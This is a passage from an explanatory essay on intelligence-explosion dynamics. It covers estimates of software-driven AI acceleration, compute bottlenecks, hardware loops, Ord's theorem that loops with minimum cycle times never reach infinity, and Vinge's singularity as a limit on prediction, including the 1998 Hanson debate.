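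Davidson and Houlden estimate, with a good deal of guesswork, that training efficiency could reach between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times its starting level before hitting a ceiling. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, while training the first AI able to automate AI research might take 10²⁸. Matching the brain would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient. Better data and learning methods could raise efficiency further, since people spend little of their lives studying any one subject and don't live long enough to learn all that their brains could hold.

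Their simulations hold computing power constant and draw values from these ranges. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, with software and computing power both improving. Software accounts for about half of that rate, so compressing three years of progress into one requires about six years of software progress.

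At the median values, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. With r = 1.2 and Davidson and Houlden's usual assumptions about duplication and experiments, the growth exponent is only about 1.05. They estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. The speed-up cuts this to 11 days, and efficiency would reach infinity about 11 months later if there were no ceiling. In their model, though, r falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10¹⁰ times the starting level, r drops below 1 after efficiency has risen about 50-fold. By then the doubling time has fallen only from 11 days to 10, and it lengthens afterwards.

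So in the median case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump in research labour rather than the runaway loop. This makes the forecast less sensitive to whether r is slightly above or below 1, which helps because r is hard to measure. It also makes the forecast more sensitive to how much 900 times the labour can achieve with the same chips.

### Experiments need chips too

The estimates of r come from decades when researchers had more computing power every year, which they used to train experimental models and compare methods. If those experiments were responsible for much of the progress, adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve much less than the estimates suggest.

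How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for combining two inputs. With equal weights on computing power K and research labour L, research effort is

F = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity. Let both inputs start at 1 and hold K there. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the term with L shrinks to zero as the number of researchers rises. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

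| Elasticity | 30 times the researchers | 900 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 (5/7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 12 | 300 | no ceiling |

Duplicated effort lowers these figures further. With λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research effort speeds up progress only eightfold.

If σ is below 1, a runaway on fixed chips requires β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, the condition is the earlier one, that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, half of λ must exceed β. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so their forecast has no such ceiling.

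Even if research speed has a ceiling, efficiency can still improve a lot. Suppose that β is 0.5 and unlimited AI labour makes research eight times faster. Growth slows as ideas get harder to find, but efficiency rises 64-fold before growth returns to its old rate. If the initial speed-up is only 1.5-fold, which is what an elasticity of 0.5 allows with λ = 0.6, efficiency rises only 2.3-fold by that point.

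### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If computing can easily replace researchers, companies should respond by buying much more of it.

On that test σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so computing and researchers substitute easily for each other. As computing became much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs.

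But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the company's best model, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The best models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if extra researchers could not replace them. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of the best models, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they treat the result as roughly zero.

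The two estimates imply opposite answers, and the data are too limited to show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and the wage figures for many years come from job advertisements and similar sources.

The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu could not observe research computing. They assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs.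 The estimates may differ partly because of definitions, and using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

### Can better software make experiments cheaper?

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Eth and Davidson add that algorithmic improvements have made training runs more efficient, so the delay in the loop might also shrink.

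This reply works if experiments of a fixed size remain useful, but not if they have to grow in step with the best model, because better algorithms raise the effective computing power available for experiments and for the best model in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu make this point, and Eth and Davidson accept that tests on small models may be a poor guide to much larger ones.

Davidson and Houlden make a stronger reply by pointing out that more computing power has not let companies run more full-size experiments, because the best models have grown along with the supply of chips. If only large experiments mattered, research effort would have been flat for years, and progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Instead, according to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress has been fairly steady.

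That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it could also be because researchers have become better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small experiments. This would, in effect, give them more large experiments from the same chips. AI researchers might improve these predictions further, or people may already have achieved most of the possible gain.

Interviews with AI researchers provide more direct evidence. According to Davidson and Houlden, researchers thought that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by about 40%. This suggests that computing power matters less than labour for moderate changes, but it provides little evidence about the case in question, where each researcher would have 900 times less computing power than now.

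### How strong the loop was in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for people to try to measure the loop directly, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the available evidence. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview put the gain among its own staff at roughly fourfold. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

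None of these figures measures the speed of research. Lines of code are an input to research, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. On tests of AI research, the models usually improved a program's performance more than people given 8 to 40 hours did, but they did poorly on complex debugging. Every measure is rising, although how much AI speeds up research remains unclear.

Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the loop could sustain an acceleration with no growth in human staff or computing power. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

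- the returns to research, which they take to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year
- the percentage by which research productivity rises when AI capability rises by one point on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results
- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a given proportion, which scaling studies put at about 6.5

The loop strength exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That gives a loop strength of about 0.6, too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration.

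A loop of strength 0.6 still adds to progress. Any efficiency gain from other causes leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. The total would be five times the original at a strength of 0.8 and unlimited at 1. The 9% value also seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

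The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only the main phase of training, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold again. The calculation shows which quantities companies should publish, but it can't yet reliably show which side of the threshold they are on.

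### Spurts that stop

Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of a system than others, particularly where a quick test shows whether a change has worked. Suppose that half of the computation used in training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Improving the first process can then cut the total by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that hasn't improved accounts for most of the computation. A process may also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast on that chip.

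Tasks that only people can do would hold research back in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology. Higher efficiency provides more AI labour for tasks AI can already do, while higher capability reduces the share of tasks that still need people. Its model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it addresses only the human bottleneck.

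Acceleration could also stay within a narrow range of skills. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where success is easy to check, while improving more slowly at work whose quality is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues would then expect algorithmic efficiency to accelerate but not economic output. This would meet the equation's definition of a software explosion, but it would affect most people much less than the explosion Good had in mind.

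### Chips, memory and power

If the software loop stalls, the two loops that run through hardware could still restart it. A 2026 model by Davidson and others, which Cunningham and colleagues build on, adds the strengths of the loops. In the economic loop, more capable AI earns more money, which buys the chips and data that produce more capable AI. The loops only need a combined strength of 1, so a software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5, which add up to 1.1, are enough.

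The economic loop is slower because it depends on factory production. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist takes about a year. If a new design is twice as fast, total computing power at the end of that year is only 50% higher than it would have been with the old design. Improvements to the machines that print chips take longer, since engineers have to build and install the machines before any chips come out.

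Producing more AI processors also requires more fast memory, data centres and electricity, because a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. Suppose processor output doubles every year and memory output doubles every two years. After four years, factories would make 16 times as many processors but only enough memory for a quarter of them. Robots that could build processor factories would have to build memory factories and power stations just as quickly.

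A limited electricity supply constrains the two hardware loops differently. Better chip designs do more computation per joule, so the chip technology loop can continue on a fixed power supply until it reaches the limits of silicon or of Landauer's principle. Doubling the number of chips of the same design doubles the power they need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI computing grows 3.3-fold a year. If the power supply stopped growing and efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the stock would grow only 1.4-fold a year.

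The eventual limits are high. Davidson and colleagues think a 100,000-fold expansion is possible on Earth. AI data centres could draw 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so an expansion of that size would need 3,000 terawatts. That is 150 times the power people now use for all purposes, and nearly 2% of the sunlight reaching the planet. Nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so if they supplied this power they would release about 9,000 terawatts of heat and warm the surface by roughly 5°C, not counting feedbacks. At one doubling a year, the expansion would take about 17 years.

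Davidson and colleagues describe several ways the loops might follow one another. In their "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about 1,000-fold and then slows, after which further progress depends on building factories. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a million-fold, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories much more quickly, so the hardware loops take over before the software loop has visibly slowed. In a gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design can sustain an acceleration, so growth begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots expand production.

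Funding may constrain the hardware loops before any of these physical limits does. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, still pay for most of their spending. If investors stopped before revenue caught up, companies would have to buy chips more slowly. The software loop would then have to continue on nearly the same hardware, which it may or may not be strong enough to do.

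## Generation time: why a loop with a minimum cycle cannot reach infinity

The equation for the software loop leaves out the roughly three months that a company needs to train each new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, concludes that a runaway loop never reaches infinity if its cycles have a minimum length, however much each cycle adds.

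### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord begins with continuous equations and lets growth depend on ability, A, in any way at all:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the wait for infinity:

time left = ∫ dA/f(A), from the present level to infinity

A has a finite-time singularity exactly when the total is finite, provided f(A) stays above zero along the way so that growth doesn't stop. When f(A) is k·A^p, the total is finite for every p above 1. Researchers who use only that equation therefore find that all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, which is not true of super-exponential growth in general.

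Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = k·A·log A. Its growth rate, k·log A, rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. The time A takes to square itself shows why A nevertheless stays finite. The table sets k so that A grows from 10 to 100 in the first year.

| f(A) | 10 to 100 | 100 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100 million | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k·A | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | never |
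| k·A·log A | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | never |
| k·A·(log A)² | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | after 2 years |

In the second row, A squares once a year, so it would take infinitely many years to reach infinity. Its growth is double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. Multiplying f(A) by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which has no singularity either, and the same holds for multiplying by further factors, such as log(log(log A)). But raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back.

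Moravec found this border before Ord. In one of his models, as Sandberg describes it, knowledge X grows at the rate (1 + log X)·X and follows the curve exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every time t. Squaring the logarithm changes the curve to exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2 (about 1.57).

Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time requires a rather special equation. Ord thinks A·log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. He later discovered that Kurzweil had defended the same formula in the same way. Ord concedes that duplicated effort, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push a real process out of this narrow range, so the range would matter little if improvement were continuous.

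### Growth in steps

Improvement in AI comes in steps. If A_n is ability after n turns of the loop, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A², ability starts at 1 and each turn lasts a month, then ability is 2 after one month, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and reaches about 10¹³ after six months. The stocks in Roodman's example of investment over several generations follow the same sequence. Ability is finite in every month because only finitely many steps have happened and each added a finite amount. With the same starting value, the solution to the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one month.

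A bank that pays 100% annual interest turns £1 into £2 in a year if it adds the interest once, and into £2.72 if it adds it continuously. Compounding continuously rather than in steps therefore makes only a modest difference to exponential growth. With p = 2, growth in monthly steps reaches 2 after the first month, while continuous growth reaches infinity. A singularity requires gains to compound infinitely many times within a finite period, which is an implicit assumption of a continuous equation.

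The generation time is different from the doubling time, though the two are easy to confuse. In the monthly example, each turn of the loop takes a month, but the average doubling time falls from 30 days in the first month to 11 days in the third and 1.4 days in the sixth, and it keeps falling toward zero. This decline shows that growth is super-exponential, but not that it is heading for a singularity.

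### The theorem

The cycles may get shorter as AI improves, so Ord lets each have its own length. Let T_n be the time that the nth cycle takes and ΔA_n the amount it adds to ability. His theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition and the second the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher whose runner must complete infinitely many stages to finish a race.

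If the cycle times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, so their gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many cycles. But if the cycle times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

Both conditions must hold. Moravec considered machines that design their successors, with each generation working faster than the last. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the cycle times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite. If it is n² times as fast, they add up to about 1.64 times the length of the first cycle, so a first cycle of two years would put the singularity 3.3 years away. The border between finite and infinite totals lies at a speed-up of n·log n·log(log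 n) and so on, the same pattern as in the continuous case.

Ord uses two loops to illustrate how sharp the border is. In the first, which has no singularity, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, which does have a singularity, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A.

The example also shows that this classification is a poor guide to speed. If A starts at 1 in both loops, the first takes it to a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second takes about 13.5 years to complete a million cycles, and A is then only about 15. Its singularity arrives after roughly 100 years, and A does not pass 2,000 until seconds before that. The first loop, which has no singularity, is therefore much more of a concern for anyone worried about powerful AI.

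### Overlapping cycles

A company need not finish one model before it starts work on the next, so a strict sequence of steps is too simple. Ord suggests an alternative in which growth is continuous but depends on ability as it was some time ago. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work this out for the equation of the software loop. If AI labour at time t depends on the models of time t − D, then

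dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A(t−D)^λ·A(t)^(1−β)

They prove that A stays finite at every date for any fixed delay D, however short the delay and however high the returns to research. During the first period of length D, the amount of labour depends only on what happened before the period began. With labour given in advance, the only feedback left is A^(1−β), whose exponent is below 1, so A cannot become infinite during that period. The same argument then applies to each later period. The result also holds if improvements arrive at random times.

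When the returns to research, r, are above 1, growth with the delay is double exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. For r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, a loop that has improved software 1,000-fold would reach a million-fold 6.4 months later and 10¹² after another 6.4 months. Without the delay, and with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, growth at the same r would reach infinity in about 17 months. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

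The proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly and others after a delay. This gap matters for the mathematics but probably not for real AI systems, since even the fastest change to a program takes some time.

### A cycle that stops shrinking

Suppose the first cycle takes 180 days, each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, and ability doubles with each cycle. If the halving could continue forever, the cycles would total 360 days and ability would be infinite on day 360.

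Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a day. The first eight cycles take 180, 90, 45 days and so on down to 1.4 days, and finish on day 359 with ability at 256 times its starting level. The ninth cycle would take 0.7 days without the minimum, but it and every later cycle take a full day. From then on ability doubles daily, which is plain exponential growth.

The table compares different minimum cycle times. The last finite level, 10¹², is the room for improvement that Davidson and colleagues give for the software loop.

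| Minimum cycle | 1,000-fold | 10¹²-fold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | day 360 | day 360 | day 360 |
| 1 day | day 361 | day 391 | never |
| 30 days | day 525 | 3.9 years | never |
| 90 days | 2.7 years | 10 years | never |
| 180 days (no acceleration) | 4.9 years | 20 years | never |

A minimum of one day removes the singularity but delays the trillion-fold improvement by only a month. A minimum of 90 days, close to the present training time, delays it by nine years. The length of the minimum therefore matters, and the theorem does not specify it. The gain per cycle matters too. If ability rose tenfold in each cycle instead of doubling, even the loop with a 90-day minimum would reach a trillion-fold improvement in just over three years.

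The loops that Ord lists range in length from decades, for inventing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips, through months, for improving the main phase of a model's training, to seconds, for rewriting a scaffold (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The shortest loops offer the least room for improvement. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffold repeatedly, but if the model inside stayed the same, it would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord therefore expects every important loop to have a minimum length, though AI might first shorten today's loops by a large factor.

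He considers it plausible that each cycle would raise ability by a constant proportion, and in that case an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster machine pace.
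4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A hyperbola could fit part of the second phase well, but the date at which it reaches infinity would be badly misleading, because the growth rate stops rising once the cycles stop getting shorter. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, the third phase would be a straight line.

### Measures that become infinite harmlessly

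All of this treats ability as a number, and whether its growth counts as exponential depends on the choice of scale. In chess, an extra 400 points of Elo rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating therefore grows linearly, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 33% a year.

A singularity is less sensitive to this choice of measure. If a number rises beyond every limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too. Taking the logarithm can change whether growth is exponential or super-exponential, but not whether or when it reaches a singularity. Ord calls two measures similar when neither can become infinite without the other.

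Some measures are not similar, and an infinity in one of them may mean very little. Engineers often report the average time a machine runs between failures. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right, and its error rate then falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when accuracy reaches 100%. This is an exact hyperbola with p = 2, though there is no feedback. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early description by the physicist Karl Schwarzschild gave an infinite value. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came only from the choice of coordinates.

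The theorem also doesn't apply to such measures, because it assumes that each cycle adds a finite amount. A single cycle that raises accuracy from 99% to 100% makes the time between failures infinite.

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of progress in AI, behaves similarly. It is the length of the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If a system has a constant 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its horizon is about 69 hours. At 0.1% the horizon is about 690 hours, and at zero it is infinite. Ord points out that a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, but might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning or to learn from few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

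In practice, nobody could observe an infinite horizon. The longest tasks in METR's current set take a person 16 hours, and METR says the set cannot be used to estimate longer horizons. Under the same assumption of constant risk, a system with a 16-hour horizon still has about a 4% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour.

Effective compute could fail as a measure of intelligence for a related reason. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration might stay within skills that are easy to check. If it does, people could still be better at some tasks even after a software explosion is complete.

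### Which ceiling comes first

Ability would hit a ceiling long before it reached infinity. The ceilings Ord lists include a maximum for intelligence itself, a lower maximum for what the resources of a single solar system can support, and the limits of silicon chips.

Software also has limits. Even the best possible neural network may use a chip much less efficiently than some unknown design would. Training data could run short, especially for skills that people cannot put into words or that depend on local circumstances. Progress might also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started the process, or because the system becomes too large and complicated to improve.

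Ord doesn't estimate which of these limits would be reached first. The limits of present technology are lower than those of physics, so they seem more likely to come first, although a sufficiently capable AI might invent a way past them. He warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it produced a perfectly rational, all-knowing mind. Two explosions could stop at very different levels, depending on the designs and data they began with.

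### How much the missing infinity matters

Every physical cycle takes some time, so the theorem rules out reaching infinity for practically every real loop, from building chip factories to rewriting a scaffold. Because it applies so widely, it does little to distinguish dangerous loops from harmless ones.

The theorem is more useful for correcting how people read data, since a growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability follows e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It rises about 1,300-fold in the first year but is finite at every date. A researcher who knows only the equation dA/dt = k·A^p would conclude from the first three months that a singularity is coming.

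Measuring growth over a limited period, however precisely, cannot settle whether a curve has a singularity. That depends on all the curve's later values, and slow growth could speed up later, or fast growth could slow down. Estimates of the returns to research or of the strength of the loop are therefore weaker evidence about what follows than about the range over which researchers made them. Ord adds that the outcome depends on tiny differences near the border, whereas measurements of AI ability are rough.

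Even the simpler task of telling acceleration from steady exponential growth can take a long time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows much more than real observers do. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. In their example without delays, an observer who accepts a 5% chance of error needs 130 improvements if each raises ability by 1%. This takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves ten months before ability would reach infinity. If each improvement doubles ability, nine are enough, but they take 17 months and leave less than two months.

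In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI that helps build better AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because a loop with a minimum cycle can still improve software a trillion-fold in just over a year, as in the example above. A low ceiling or sharply diminishing returns would support it better.

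Ord cautions that the process could still be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety work and society's ability to respond might not keep up. He suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and the later training on problems with checkable answers. Companies can measure generation times more easily than the returns to research, because they know when each training run began and ended.

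## Vinge's prediction horizon: a limit on forecasters

If companies reported how long each training run takes, outsiders could better forecast how fast AI will improve, but they might still be unable to forecast what the improved AI would do. The best-known statement of this difficulty is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a short essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

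Vinge listed four ways this could happen. Engineers could build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. People could become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists could improve the brain itself. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Vinge based his forecast on decades of steady hardware improvement, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

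The dates were less certain than the smooth trend suggests. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of a brain, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the larger gap takes about 46 years longer than closing the smaller one. Vinge accepted that if the larger estimate was right, the singularity might never happen. In that case, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

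### An explosion and a horizon in one essay

Vinge argues for an explosion by comparing it with evolution. Animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, but people can simulate possibilities in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, and that progress would probably include even more intelligent machines. This is close to Good's argument, which Vinge quotes, and so far it concerns only the speed of change.

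He then defines the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This definition concerns what people can know. As evidence, he mentions science fiction writers, who could once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead but now met an "opaque wall" much closer to the present. He had used a similar image in a 1983 magazine article, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which compared the coming change to the impenetrable space-time at the centre of a black hole.

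Vinge never settles which idea is the main one. In one passage he calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and in another he says the essence is the intellectual runaway. An explosion and a horizon can each occur without the other. Suppose a machine becomes a million times more capable in a week, but everyone knows that its only goal is to prove theorems. That would be an explosion without a horizon, because people could still predict roughly what the machine would do next. The opposite case appears in the email debate of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), where Damien Sullivan imagined human minds dissolving into a shared pool of thinking abilities. He suggested that a novelist could no longer write stories about such beings, while an economist might notice only a modest rise in output.

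### Speed, intelligence and small causes

Vinge's wall could mean that change will be too fast to follow. He imagines a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so the prisoner gets a year of thought for every 32 seconds of the captors' time. The captors' forecasts of the prisoner's next move would always be out of date, but with enough time they could understand the plan, because the prisoner is only a fast human being. Vinge calls this kind of sped-up mind "weak superhumanity". The world outside may also change more slowly than ideas do. Hanson pointed out in the 1998 debate that people have always had many more ideas than they could put into use.

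A stronger claim is that a lesser mind cannot model a greater one, however much time it has. Vinge's "strong superhumanity" differs in kind from human intelligence. He doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years, and he suspects that people would be similarly unable to understand a strongly superhuman mind.

Even without a superhuman mind, prediction can fail because small causes have large effects. In an 1873 essay that Transpolitica quotes, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", where influences too small for a finite being to take into account have results of the greatest importance. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that starts a forest fire and a word that starts a war. On a ridge between two valleys, an imperceptible push determines which valley a traveller ends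 up in, so nobody can predict the outcome. Maxwell used "singular" in this sense 85 years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example is the usual argument that a lesser mind cannot model a greater one. Only an equally strong player could predict Deep Blue's moves, but it doesn't follow that a weaker player can predict nothing.

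If a club player faces a program rated 800 Elo points higher, the program's odds of winning are 100 to 1 (ignoring draws), so a forecast that it will win is right 99% of the time. If the player also tries to guess each of the program's moves and is right half the time, the chance of guessing every move in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion. Against an even stronger program, the player could forecast the result more reliably but would probably guess fewer of the moves.

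The forecast works because the rules define winning and the program tries to win. Someone who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent is good at reaching it, can predict the result without knowing its plans. But a spectator who didn't know whether the program was trying to win or to lose couldn't predict the moves or the result, even if they knew the program had a high rating. Forecasters would be in the same position with a superhuman machine whose goals nobody knew.

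A forecast of who will win a chess game also leaves out most of the game, including which pieces survive. Similarly, people can't work out what will happen to them after a singularity just from a forecast that a superintelligence will achieve its goals.

### The 1998 exchange

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998, they and anyone else who wanted to join argued about it on an email list.

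Bostrom's comment separated very rapid progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. He asked whether rapid progress and superintelligence would count as a singularity if people could still predict events. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people know nothing about the world after the singularity and cannot find out. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could foresee the effects of any present action.

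Bostrom thought some things are predictable. A superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, and if several competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. More detailed forecasts could start from values. People will build the first superintelligence, so unless they make a serious mistake it will have the values they give it, and it will be powerful enough to make the world fit them. A forecaster therefore needs a fairly short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, each corresponding to a final state the world might settle into.

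This extends the chess argument from a game to history, but it assumes that the builders can reliably give a machine the values they intend. If they can't, knowing their values is little help in predicting what the machine will do. Bostrom also admitted that knowing which value a machine has might not help much. If its goal were to maximize pleasure in the universe, people might still be unable to work out what such a universe would look like.

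Vinge suggested that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and can often follow an explanation of something they could not have invented. He expected the view of the future to fade gradually, as it always has, rather than end at a particular point.

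Hal Finney argued that even insects can predict human behaviour in a limited way (Finney et al.). A butterfly doesn't know what a person is, but it avoids large animals, which works as a prediction about people who try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches cope with human behaviour well enough to live off it. People might manage equally simple predictions about superhuman minds. This is only mildly reassuring, because no cockroach could have predicted insecticide, and people would most want to know about events of that sort.

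During the debate, Vinge narrowed his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This is much weaker than calling the future unknowable. He said his intuition still favoured the stronger version, although over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible.

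Hanson was not satisfied, because he had wanted a definite claim to test. He complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds, and that the concept no longer included Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed. In an earlier post, *Singularity*, Hanson had explained that the dates matter because most thoughtful people would accept that the world of a billion years from now is hard to envision, but few would accept that superhuman AI will appear within decades and transform the world within a few years after that.

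Michael Lorrey argued that a horizon moves with the observer, so people who become more intelligent as technology advances will see further ahead and never reach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" because the change could be as large as the one from an embryo to a child. It is unclear whether the observer would still be the same person after a change that large.

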